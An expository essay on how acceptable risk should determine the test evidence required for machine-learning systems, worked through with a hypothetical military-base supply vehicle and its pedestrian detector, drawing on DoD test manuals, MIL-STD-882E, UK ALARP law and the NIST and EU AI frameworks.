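# How Acceptable Risk Sets the Evidence a Machine-Learning System Needs: Measures of Performance, Effectiveness and Suitability

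## Risk, assurance and the three kinds of measure

Test and evaluation means finding out whether a machine does what people need, and what harm it might do, before they come to depend on it. Engineers have tested aircraft, vehicles and ordinary software for decades, but machine learning complicates the work because developers no longer write all the rules a system follows. Much of the vocabulary comes from American defence procurement, where testers report on a new system before the armed services buy it in quantity, but the ideas apply equally to a medical device or a driverless taxi.

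A hypothetical unmanned ground vehicle can illustrate these terms. It carries supplies around a military base, from a depot to the kitchens, workshops and clinic. A camera films the road ahead, and the vehicle brakes if a detector trained on pictures of people reports someone in its path. Staff load and unload the vehicle, and a supervisor can stop it by radio. Everything on board except the detector is conventional engineering.

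### Risk and assurance

Risk is the severity of a harm combined with the probability that it happens (official scales grade each in steps). For the supply vehicle, the harm that matters most is hitting someone. Risk tolerance is the level of risk that the responsible person or body will accept for a given use and benefit. For example, a base commander might accept a risk to get blood to the clinic but refuse the same risk for a load of stationery. Residual risk, which somebody has to accept or refuse, is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place, here the detector, the radio stop and perhaps a speed limit.

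Assurance means grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined use, will do what its owners intend without unacceptable risk. Developers often present those grounds in an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a stated claim about the system is true.

The same risk can come with different levels of assurance. Suppose two bases buy the same vehicle for the same job. One tries it for an afternoon in an empty car park; the other runs it for a year among pedestrians without trouble. The risk to a pedestrian is the same at both, but only the second base has much reason to believe that it is low. Testing directly changes how confident the owner can justifiably be that the risk is low, but it makes the vehicle safer only if somebody acts on the results.

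### Learned components and their data

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. An AI-enabled system contains one or more learned components, along with other hardware, software and its users. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats older kinds of AI, in which people write the rules, as "just software" that ordinary test methods can handle. Learned models are harder to test. A computer vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and these generally have no plain meaning that a tester could check against a specification. Small changes in the input can also produce large changes in the output. A tester can't tell by inspecting the supply vehicle's detector whether it will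 recognise a man carrying a ladder. Mathematical proof can help with some such questions, and the guidebook recommends it as a supplement, but testers mostly have to run the component on examples and count how often it is right.

What they count depends on which data they use. Training data are the examples from which the model learns. Validation data, which come from the same population, let developers tune settings and choose between versions. Test data stay aside until the learning is complete, since a model can do well on examples it has already met without having learned anything that carries over to new ones. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds a fourth set, independent test data, which testers keep from the developers altogether and which should include conditions unlike those in training. For the supply vehicle that might mean footage of snow, or of another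 base. (The department now styles itself the Department of War, as on the Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page, but its test documents from 2024 and 2025 carry the older name.)

### What a detector gets right and wrong

A detector that answers yes or no has four possible outcomes. It can report a person who is there (a hit), fail to report a person who is there (a miss), report a person who is not there (a false alarm), or correctly report nothing (a correct rejection). The machine-learning terms for these are true positive, false negative, false positive and true negative.

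Suppose testers drive the supply vehicle past a marked point 1,000 times, with a person in the path on 100 of the passes, and get these invented counts:

| | Detector reports a person | Detector reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the path | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Path clear | 30 false alarms | 870 correct rejections | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity or probability of detection, is the share of the people present that the detector finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are right, here 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 960 out of 1,000, or 96 per cent.

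Accuracy is the best-looking score but gives the base the least information. A detector that never reported anybody would still be 90 per cent accurate on these passes, because the path is clear on 900 of them, but a machine relying on it would run into all 100 people. The Department of Defense makes the same point in its guidebook, using the example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack and is almost perfectly accurate but useless.

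Single scores that combine precision and recall have a related weakness. The most common is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is about 82 per cent for these counts. If the figures were swapped, so that precision was 90 per cent and recall 75 per cent, F1 would be the same, but the detector would miss 25 people instead of 10. A base commander would care about that difference, so the guidebook makes testers responsible for checking that the metrics reflect what users value.

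Precision also depends on how often people appear. If they appear on one pass in 100 instead of one in 10, the same detector on 10,000 passes would still find 90 of the 100 people present, but at the same false-alarm rate it would raise 330 false alarms on the 9,900 clear passes. Precision would fall from 75 to about 21 per cent. A precision figure therefore means little without the mix of conditions in which it was measured. Recall does not depend on how often people appear, although it may well depend on who they are, what they are wearing and how dark it is.

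Neither precision nor recall includes correct rejections, which matter for a delivery vehicle because every false alarm on a clear road causes a needless stop. The counts also don't show which ten people the detector missed. Missing ten people at the edge of the lane in thick fog is a different problem from missing ten in the middle of the lane at noon. According to the guidebook, evaluators must tie the four outcomes to "mission effectiveness", and that takes more than one kind of measure.

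### Performance, effectiveness and suitability

The US Defense Acquisition University's glossary (DAU, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of measure. A measure of performance (MOP) is a quantifiable feature of the particular system, such as its speed, payload or range. A measure of effectiveness (MOE) concerns mission accomplishment, meaning the results of using the system in its expected environment with the other systems it has to work with. A measure of suitability (MOS) concerns whether users can support the item where they intend to use it, and typically deals with readiness, reliability and maintenance.

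The standard illustration of the first two measures is a road trip. In *Metrics*, a chapter of the American textbook *Systems Engineering Fundamentals*, the measure of effectiveness is that a fully loaded vehicle must get from Washington to Tampa, Florida, on a single tank of fuel. The measure of performance that follows from it is a range of at least 1,000 miles. The measure of effectiveness describes a need and leaves open what sort of vehicle will meet it, while the measure of performance is a property of one vehicle that an engineer can check on a track. The road distance is roughly 900 miles, so the required range includes some margin, but a vehicle that covered 1,000 miles on a flat track, empty and at a steady speed, could still run out of fuel short of Tampa with a full load in summer traffic. The range requirement is an estimate of what the trip demands, so the only way to be sure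 it is sufficient is to make the trip.

Roedler and Jones (2005), in *Technical Measurement*, a guide that they wrote for the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) and its partners, explain the difference by point of view. An MOE belongs to the buyer and does not depend on any particular solution. An MOP belongs to the supplier and describes what the chosen solution can do, whether or not anybody wants it done. Engineers use MOPs to verify that a system meets its stated requirements and MOEs to validate that it meets the need behind them. (This "validation" has nothing to do with the validation data of machine learning, an unlucky clash of terms.)

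For the supply vehicle, one measure of each kind is enough to start with:

- Performance: the share of encounters with a person in which the detector reports that person, which is recall counted by encounter.
- Effectiveness: the share of deliveries that arrive on time.
- Suitability: the hours in a day for which the vehicle is available for use.

A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on the others. A detector that reports a person at every shadow would have excellent recall but would delay the vegetable deliveries to the kitchens. A vehicle may make every delivery on time when it runs but spend half the week in the workshop. On-time delivery also depends on much besides the detector, including how fast the staff load, how crowded the roads are and whether the supervisor trusts the vehicle enough to leave it alone.

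### Where usage differs

Sources arrange the three measures differently. AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence procurement, puts effectiveness on top and divides it into measures of performance and measures of suitability. *Metrics* puts effectiveness and suitability side by side and derives the performance measures from both. Roedler and Jones treat suitability as a type of performance measure, but allow that some projects may need to track it separately. The National Research Council's *Glossary and Acronyms* (1998) omits suitability measures from its list, and notes that testers may observe an MOE directly or have to build it up from several MOPs.

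INCOSE's guide also includes technical performance measures, each of which tracks one element of the design during development. In the Tampa case these would be fuel consumption, weight, tank size and drag. Roedler and Jones give the example of a satellite that must last eight years (effectiveness). It needs four orbital corrections a year, or 32 in total, and a final de-orbit burn equivalent to three more, so it must carry propulsion for the equivalent of 35 corrections (performance). That requires 17.5 litres of propellant, and engineers track the tank volume every quarter, long before the satellite is ready to launch.

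Most of these are differences in labelling, but whether suitability counts as part of effectiveness has consequences. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines operational effectiveness and operational suitability separately, and the department's test agencies evaluate each of them. Effectiveness is how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Suitability is how well users can put the system into the field and keep it there, which depends on reliability, maintenance, training and staffing, among other things. If suitability were only part of effectiveness, a vehicle's strong delivery record could hide the fact that it overworks its mechanics, so it seems safer to treat the two separately, as the testers do.

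These schemes differ on where safety belongs. Roedler and Jones list it among the criteria of effectiveness. The Department of Defense instruction lists it under suitability, and the department's manual on AI-enabled systems has testers consider it for both. For the supply vehicle, recall strongly affects the danger to pedestrians, but it is not itself a measure of risk because it leaves out how often people step into the road, how fast the vehicle is going when they do, and how badly a collision would hurt them.

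### Developmental and operational testing

Testers gather evidence through developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still working on the system, to find faults and check the design against its requirements. Driving the supply vehicle past a dummy on a test track is one example. Operational testing has representative users operate the system in realistic conditions, to judge its effectiveness and suitability. For the supply vehicle, this could mean having the depot's own staff use it for a month with real cargo and real pedestrians. According to the National Research Council glossary, developmental testing determines "if and how the system works", while operational testing determines when and where it will work.

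The National Academies' chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Department of the Air Force traditionally ran developmental and operational testing as successive phases. An aircraft that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. The chapter concludes that this division, which had served for some 70 years, fails for AI because a deployed model is certain to meet conditions that its training data did not contain. Developers then have to retrain the model, and testers have to evaluate it again on both the new conditions and the old ones. On this argument, the two kinds of testing still have different purposes, but one no longer ends before the other begins. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction likewise encourages operational testers to use data from developmental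 events where the data are good enough, but it still requires dedicated operational tests.

### How much evidence, and of what

These definitions don't determine how many passes the testers should drive, or whether a month at the depot is long enough. One answer is that the acceptable risk should determine how much evidence the decision-maker demands, and the three kinds of measure should determine what it must be evidence of. On that view, a commander with very little tolerance for injuries would want a great deal of evidence about detections per encounter, but would need much less about whether stationery arrives on time.

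It is not obvious that testing works this way, or that it should. The US Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.100* (2024) gives nine example factors for planners to weigh when they set the level of test, meaning how much independent testing a system needs. Sensitivity to failure or compromise is only one of them. Others include the complexity of the system, the quality of its requirements and how closely the test conditions resemble real operations. Some of these may turn out to be forms of risk. Others look more like reasons to doubt the existing evidence, which would call for more testing even if the tolerance for risk had not changed.

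## Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and who accepts it

Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before testing starts if that decision is to determine how much evidence a system needs. American defence programmes name the possible harms, rate each one by severity and probability, use a matrix to find the risk level for that combination, and take the result to an official with the authority to accept risks at that level. The method comes from the Department of Defense's 2012 standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E).

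The Department of Defense amended MIL-STD-882E on 27 September 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, this "Change 1" mainly added considerations of civilian harm in military operations, and the listed edits do not change the risk tables. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists it as the most current version. A full revision may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but a new edition would need the group's recommendation and a council's approval.

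### Naming and grading the harms

In the standard, a hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, and a mishap is the accident itself. For the supply vehicle, one hazard is that the detector fails to report someone in the path, and the mishap is the collision. Other hazards include a crate that can slide off during unloading, a battery that can catch fire, and a detector so prone to false alarms that the vehicle brakes for no reason in front of a lorry. Analysts look for hazards across the whole life of the system, using accident records and experience with similar machines. They enter each hazard in a tracking log with its initial risk assessment, the risk level the program manager is aiming for and, eventually, the record of who accepted the risk.

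Each hazard then gets one of four severity categories:

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

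The standard also grades environmental damage, which matters little for this vehicle. The category depends on the worst plausible result of a mishap, not the usual one. A heavy vehicle at road speed could kill a pedestrian, so hitting one at that speed is catastrophic. At walking pace, the worst plausible result might be a crushed foot, which would make the collision critical. The scale grades injuries coarsely. An injury to one pedestrian counts as marginal even if it requires a month in hospital, provided the pedestrian recovers fully.

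Probability has five levels, plus a sixth, "eliminated", for hazards that are no longer there. The matrix combines the two grades into a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.001 to 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
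| Remote (0.000001 to 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 0.000001) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The numbers come from an appendix that the Department of Defense offers only as guidance. The binding part of the standard defines the levels mostly in words (a remote mishap is "unlikely, but possible" in the life of an item) and requires each programme to document any numerical definitions it uses.

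A probability also needs a unit of exposure, and the choice of unit can change where a risk falls in the matrix. Suppose a supply vehicle causes an average of one critical injury per 100,000 operating hours. The probability per hour is 0.00001, which is remote, so the risk is Medium. If the same vehicle works 2,000 hours a year for ten years, it will run for 20,000 hours, and the expected number of injuries over its life is 0.2. That figure falls in the frequent range, so the risk is High, even though such an injury is not likely to happen often in the ordinary sense. The appendix allows hours, miles, years or the life of one item as the unit, without choosing between them. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), a set of local rules for an Air Force test centre, calls a hazard probability "without meaning" unless it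 comes with a specific exposure period. It would be sensible to fix that period before calculating the probability.

After grading a hazard, engineers try to lower the grade. The standard ranks five ways to do this. The best is to eliminate the hazard through design, followed by changing the design to make harm less likely or less severe, adding engineered safety features, and adding warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. A separate road from the depot to the kitchens would keep most pedestrians out of the vehicle's path, and a lower top speed would make collisions less severe. The detector and its brakes are an engineered safety feature, so they rank third.

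The supervisor's radio stop depends on a person, and the Arnold Engineering Development Complex limits how much risk reduction analysts can attribute to human action. Its rules put the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. Analysts who rely on human action to reduce a high or medium risk therefore can't rate the mishap probability below level C ("occasional" in the standard). On the standard's matrix, a catastrophic hazard at that level is still High.

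### Who may accept the risk

The level of a risk determines who can accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a program manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to someone at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks go to the acquisition executive of the service concerned or of the whole department. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no later change to this instruction, although some of the titles have changed. The Air Force renamed its program executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives" from 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

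For serious and high risks, a user representative must formally agree before the official accepts the risk. The representative is a command or agency that speaks for the people who will use the system or, in a trial, the one responsible for the people exposed. It must be at a level equivalent to the official's, presumably so that rank alone can't settle a disagreement.

Someone must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. Slides published in 2012 by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) date this policy to 7 March 2007. The policy covers trials as well as everyday use. Before testers drive an unfinished supply vehicle among pedestrians, for example, someone must accept the risk of that particular trial, with the hardware and software in their current state. That person has less evidence than anyone will have later, because the trial is meant to produce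 it, which is a good reason to begin with dummies on a closed road.

Organisations can adapt the scheme with approval. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex uses three levels instead of four and keeps every signature in-house. Its commander accepts the top level, the head of a group or division the middle one, and the head of a squadron the lowest. The centre reviews these risks every one, two or three years respectively, and whenever the system changes. So two vehicles with the same hazard could need signatures from people of very different rank, depending on who owns them. (How acceptance works in practice is a separate matter from who has the authority on paper.)

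None of this sets an upper limit on the risk that can be accepted. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Under the matrix, a High risk goes to a senior official, who may accept it, but the matrix contains no figure to compare it with.

### Reasonably practicable, and no worse than before

British law instead requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Engineers usually express this as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The Court of Appeal had already explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after an unsupported mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly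 disproportionate to the risk it averts. In court, the employer has to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

Suppose the supply vehicle causes one serious injury per 100,000 hours, and an extra radar costing £3,000 would halve the rate. Over 20,000 hours the radar would prevent 0.1 serious injuries, at a cost of £30,000 per injury prevented. An employer would struggle to call that grossly disproportionate, so the radar should probably be fitted, even if the commander was content with the original rate. The radar wouldn't change the risk's rating on the American matrix, because both hourly rates count as remote. Under the American standard, programmes must reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance, but they don't have to show that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate.

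In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. It regards a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The duty to consider reasonable precautions matters most between these figures.

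A third rule compares a new system with the one it replaces. French railways call it *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), and it requires a new transport system to present no more total risk than a comparable existing one. The word "overall" allows the new system to be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) similarly held that the authorities should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human drivers do.

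This rule requires an accident record for the old system, which the other two don't strictly need. If the base's manned trucks seriously injure one person per 200,000 hours, a supply vehicle that injures one per 100,000 fails, whatever the rank of the officer who accepted the risk. If the trucks injure one per 50,000 hours, the vehicle passes easily, and the rule gives no reason to fit the £3,000 radar.

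How much risk is acceptable also depends heavily on the baseline chosen. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", a more demanding standard than the average of all drivers, which includes drunk and exhausted ones. There is no baseline for a machine that does something entirely new.

These rules are compatible, so a cautious base could apply all three. It would then need a signature from the right official, a record of the precautions it rejected and what they would have cost, and a fair comparison with the trucks. Only the signature is an American defence requirement.

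### When the organisation sets its own tolerance

General guidance on AI mostly leaves the figure to the organisation. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST notes that tolerance depends on the application, on law and policy, and on the organisation's own priorities, and that it may change over time. It does ask organisations to determine and document their tolerance, and advises them to stop development and deployment safely where the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already happening. A base that followed this guidance would have a written tolerance for the supply vehicle, but would have to find the number elsewhere.

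The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires them to describe and justify how they will decide whether a systemic risk, such as help with making biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model, is acceptable. The developer must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also include a safety margin for uncertainty, and should proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by these criteria. The developer still sets the criteria, but the regulator can compare its eventual decision with what it wrote down beforehand.

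### From a tolerance to a limit on misses

Suppose that the base commander, after looking at the record of the trucks, will accept at most one serious injury to a pedestrian per 100,000 operating hours. To turn this into a requirement for the detector, the engineers need to know how often the vehicle meets someone in its path and what happens when the detector misses them. Say that the vehicle meets a person twice an hour, and that it has an independent backup, perhaps a bumper with its own distance sensor and brake, which fails to stop the vehicle in 1 of every 100 misses. If every encounter in which both fail ends in a serious injury, then

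injuries per hour = encounters per hour × share missed × share of misses in which the backup fails.

The commander's limit is 0.00001 injuries per hour, so the detector may miss at most 0.00001 / (2 × 0.01) = 0.0005 of encounters, or one in 2,000.

The detector in the earlier invented counts was 96 per cent accurate but missed 10 people out of 100. If it missed the same share in use, with the same backup, the vehicle would seriously injure someone every 500 hours on average. That is 200 times the accepted rate, so the detector is far from good enough for this job.

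The limit is only as reliable as the other numbers in the formula. If a new barracks opens and the vehicle starts to meet ten people an hour, the limit falls to 0.0001 even though the commander's tolerance hasn't changed. If the accepted rate also has to cover falling crates and battery fires, the detector's failures can account for only part of it. The assumption that every double failure causes a serious injury is pessimistic, because people can jump out of the way. If only one double failure in ten seriously injured someone, the detector could miss 0.005 of encounters, but the engineers would need evidence of how often people avoid serious injury.

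The Department of Defense standard says that the failure probability of a software function is hard to determine and can't come from historical data, so it grades the rigour of software work by severity and by how much control the software has. A numerical limit can therefore be hard to apply to software. A learned detector is a partial exception, because testers can count its misses on realistic examples.

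### Why independence needs evidence

Without any credit for the backup, the calculation becomes 0.00001 / 2 = 0.000005, or one miss in 200,000 encounters. Credit for the backup raises the allowed miss rate a hundredfold. Any programme struggling to meet the stricter limit will be tempted to claim that credit, but it shouldn't do so based only on an assumption.

The formula uses the backup's failure rate in the encounters that the detector has missed. These are rare by design, so the engineers will probably test the backup on ordinary encounters, find that it fails in 1 of 100, and use that figure. This is valid only if the backup is no more likely to fail when the detector has failed. Fog could make both more likely to fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of encounters happen in fog, that half of the detector's misses are among them, and that the backup fails half the time in fog and about 1 time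 in 200 otherwise. Both components would still pass their separate tests, because the backup's overall failure rate is still 1 in 100 and the detector still misses only 0.0005 of encounters. But the backup fails in about a quarter of the detector's misses, so the vehicle seriously injures someone about every 4,000 hours, about 25 times as often as the commander accepted.

Fog is only one possible cause of shared failure. The two systems may share a power supply or a set of brakes, or both may have trouble with someone crouching to tie a shoelace. A supervisor who watches the road through the vehicle's own camera is not independent of a detector that uses the same camera. To justify the credit, the engineers would have to look for shared causes in the design and test the backup under the conditions in which the detector does worst, ideally on the encounters it missed. If they can't, they should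 give the backup less credit or none.

### Objections to stated tolerances

A common complaint is that in practice nobody states a tolerance, or somebody states it only after seeing the results. The standard doesn't rule this out. An official could read in a test report that the vehicle causes one serious injury per 30,000 hours, and decide that this was acceptable all along. The tracking log offers some protection because it records the program manager's target and keeps the initial assessment as a fixed baseline. But the target is only a plan, and officials can still accept the risk if the program misses it.

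The obvious remedy is to write down the figure before the tests and to record the date, reason and signature for any later change. Some changes are legitimate. For example, the base might discover halfway through that the clinic needs blood deliveries at night, and decide that this benefit justifies more risk. The record lets others distinguish that change from one where the only new information was a disappointing test. The complaint may well be accurate about practice, but it seems to me a reason to state tolerances early rather than give them up.

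A more technical criticism of risk matrices is that they hide large differences within a cell. "Remote" covers everything from one in a thousand to one in a million, so two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 1,000. NDIA slides from 2005 give an unflattering history of these numbers, which were "done by committee (like a camel)". The committee had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure that came from munitions work and seemed unapproachable.

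Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order, as Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, and the American matrix does this too. A 2-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million is a Serious risk with an expected loss of $20. A 9-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million is only Medium, yet its expected loss is $900. The program manager can accept the second alone, while the first needs a more senior official. Giving disasters some extra weight is defensible, and the Arnold Engineering Development Complex says the uneven scaling of its own matrix expresses hazard aversion, but probably nobody chose this particular weighting on purpose. It is best to use the matrix to find the right official, and to give that official the underlying rate as well as the colour of the cell, because the limit of 0.0005 came from a rate and could not have been derived from a matrix.

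The people who accept a risk are often not the people who bear it. An acquisition executive who signs for the supply vehicle may never walk across the base, whereas the kitchen staff do so every day. Under the American scheme, the officials furthest from the vehicle decide whether to accept the worst risks. Their seniority gives them a wider view and more power to pay for a fix, and the user representative's agreement gives the exposed people some voice, though not the chance to consent for themselves. Visiting contractors and soldiers' children are represented even less well, because the command that uses the vehicle may not have them in mind. The British figures partly address this problem by setting a limit for the public that is ten times stricter than the one for workers. A base could similarly set a separate, lower tolerance for people who get nothing from the deliveries.

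Finally, refusing a system also carries risks, which a matrix omits if it lists only the new system's hazards. Suppose that the manned trucks seriously injure one person per 50,000 hours, and that the supply vehicles would actually meet the commander's limit of one per 100,000. A fleet of ten works 20,000 hours a year, so each year of delay leads to 0.2 additional serious injuries on average, and a commander should know this before demanding another year of testing. Comparing the new system with the old one brings these injuries into the decision, and so does setting a tolerance that takes account of the benefit.

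However, the argument for haste holds only if the new vehicles are as safe as their makers hope, which is what the tests are meant to establish. With the detector that misses one person in ten, the same fleet would seriously injure about 40 people in its first year. When deploying too early could do so much more harm than waiting, a short delay is usually better, at least until there is enough evidence to rule out the worst cases.

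## Turning a level of risk into a demand for evidence

Once the base commander has stated a tolerance, somebody has to work out what evidence would show that the supply vehicle stays within it. Most regimes grade systems by how much harm a failure could do, usually with some adjustment for other factors, and list the work required for each grade. American defence policy leaves much of the grading of operational tests to a team's judgement, while the standards for cars, aircraft and industrial plant rely more on fixed tables.

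### Two assessments before the test plan

The Department of Defense (DoD) 2024 instruction on operational testing requires two assessments, a mission-based risk assessment and a risk-based level of test, which together should produce a "defensible scope" for the tests. The program manager sets up a test team at the start of the program to carry out both. The team includes independent testers, users, safety officers, intelligence staff and, where appropriate, experts in statistics and AI.

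In the mission-based risk assessment, the team works out what could stop a unit equipped with the system from doing its job. *DoDM 5000.100*, the DoD's manual on test strategies (DoD, 2024), lists the inputs as the mission, the operating environment (climate, terrain, vegetation) and the opposing forces, including any threats that apply only to AI components. The team combines simulations and statistical models with expert judgement. The manual's example uses system-theoretic process analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control and looks for commands that would be dangerous if given wrongly, late or not at all. The assessment produces a list of critical vulnerabilities, in the order they should be dealt with, and recommendations on design, testing and tactics.

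An enemy trying to disrupt the supply vehicle's deliveries might jam the supervisor's radio stop, tamper with the training images, or find a clothing pattern that prevents the detector from recognising the wearer as a person. If the team found that jamming was easy and that the vehicle kept driving when it lost the signal, the team would probably recommend redesigning the vehicle to stop when the signal is lost, then testing it with a jammer beside the road to the clinic.

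DoD's description of this assessment concentrates on threats, so the assessment is better suited to enemies than to accidents. But the worst hazard on the base is an accident in which a cook steps out from behind a lorry, so that hazard has to get into the test plan another way. The department's manual on AI-enabled systems requires a strategy for evaluating system safety, and the hazard tracking log is the obvious place to start.

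The risk-based level of test concerns how much testing to do. The team sets it separately for each decision about the programme, and also decides how much data it can take from earlier tests. Of the nine example factors in DoD's manual, only sensitivity to failure or compromise directly concerns the size of the harm. Complexity, the quality of the requirements, user involvement and planning for fielding all affect how likely the system is to have faults or to be wrong for the job. The remaining four concern the evidence and help already available: how adequate the earlier tests were, how closely test conditions resemble operations, how well the testers understand the development process, and how much support the contractor gives.

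Suppose two suppliers offer vehicles for the same road, and the commander will accept the same risk of injury from either. One supplier provides film of 5,000 encounters at a similar base, with full records of how it collected the film. The other provides only a brochure, so its vehicle needs much more new testing. One way to read the nine factors is that acceptable risk determines how much evidence the decision needs in total, and most of the other factors affect how much of it the testers still have to collect. DoD does not describe the factors this way, and its manual assigns them no weights, so two competent teams could reach different levels from the same facts.

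The results go into the test strategy. Its central part is an "integrated decision support key", in effect a table that matches each decision with the data it requires. For each test event, the strategy must give the objective, the conditions, the length or number of runs (or how the team will set it), the sample size and, where appropriate, the statistical confidence. If the programme is on the oversight list of the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, operational testing can't start until the director approves the strategy. For other programmes, the official who decides whether the programme may proceed must approve it.

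### What low and high levels of test look like

The 2024 policy describes the level of test through factors to weigh, which makes it hard to picture. A more concrete version appears in DoD's *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems* (2010). These guidelines had three levels:

- At Level I, the testers rely mainly on data from tests that other people run. They observe some of these tests, suggest cases to include, and write their own assessment. This suits software patches and minor upgrades.
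- At Level II, typical users also carry out their tasks in a realistic environment, in an independent event aimed at the specific risks.
- At Level III, the testers run a dedicated operational test of the whole capability, and the director approves the plan.

The testers rated each risk on two scales and read off the level from an example matrix:

| Likelihood of a problem | Minimal impact on the mission | Moderate impact | Severe or catastrophic impact |
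|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | II | III | III |
| Possible | I | II | III |
| Negligible | I | I | II |

The worst risk set the level for the whole capability, and testers who were unsure about a likelihood had to rate it high. Any change that users could not reverse needed at least Level II.

For the supply vehicle, a new layout for the supervisor's screen might need only Level I, provided that the stop button stayed where it was. The testers would read the developer's results and perhaps watch a demonstration. The failure of a new detector for night driving could injure someone, so the impact would be severe, and the detector would need Level III unless the testers could reasonably assume that no problem would occur. At Level III, depot staff might run the vehicle at night for several weeks with real cargo while testers recorded every encounter.

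The guidelines did not apply to weapons. A footnote warned that a risk-based approach was "unlikely to be helpful" outside information and business systems, because other systems pose risks to life. The footnote did not explain further, but one problem is that if most failures of a system could kill someone, most of its risks fall in the right-hand column and the matrix hardly distinguishes between them. Fourteen years later the department cancelled the guidelines and required risk-based levels for systems of every kind.

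*DoDM 5000.96* (DoD, 2024), which replaces them for software, requires independent operational testing whenever development data are insufficient to evaluate the system in realistic conditions with trained users. The general instruction also requires dedicated operational tests and lets the contractor's employees take part only in the roles they will have when the system is in service. A low level of test today therefore probably means a short dedicated test and a lot of reused data.

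### What the AI manual adds

For systems with learned components, the Department of Defense adds a further list in *DoDM 5000.101*. The test strategy must take account of both risk assessments and must also include:

- data cards, which record where the data came from and how people collected and labelled them, and model cards, which give a model's capabilities, limits and measured performance
- measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, with an explanation of how the team will adapt them to the mission
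- a process for building and maintaining the test data, including the set that testers keep from the developers
- simulations, partly to cover conditions that are rare or dangerous
- plans for evaluating safety and how well people and the system work together
- evidence that the system follows the department's five ethical principles for AI
- the measures that testers will need to repeat as the system changes, and a plan for monitoring it.

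The manual requires the same items for low-risk systems as for high-risk ones, so a program that sorts the base's post needs a model card just as the supply vehicle does. The risk assessments affect how much work goes into each item. Pass marks come from the programme's requirements, not the list, so testers can enforce the limit of one miss in 2,000 encounters only if the requirements include it.

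The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that carry the right answer. The detector is a typical case. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", and the department intends to update it when test procedures for these have matured. Such systems still fall under the general instruction, so they are not exempt from operational testing, but their testers have no equivalent list to work from. If the base added a language model so that the supervisor could give the vehicle spoken orders, the manual would cover the detector and not the language model. (Oddly, it does tell test planners to allow for hallucinations, a problem associated mainly with generative models.)

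This gap has become more important since 2024. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the audit office of the US Congress, the department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The uses that GAO examined included agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks and that developers now usually build on generative models. GAO also describes a January 2026 strategy that aims to prioritise speed in AI development. This gives programmes a reason to argue for lower levels of test, although speed is a respectable aim.

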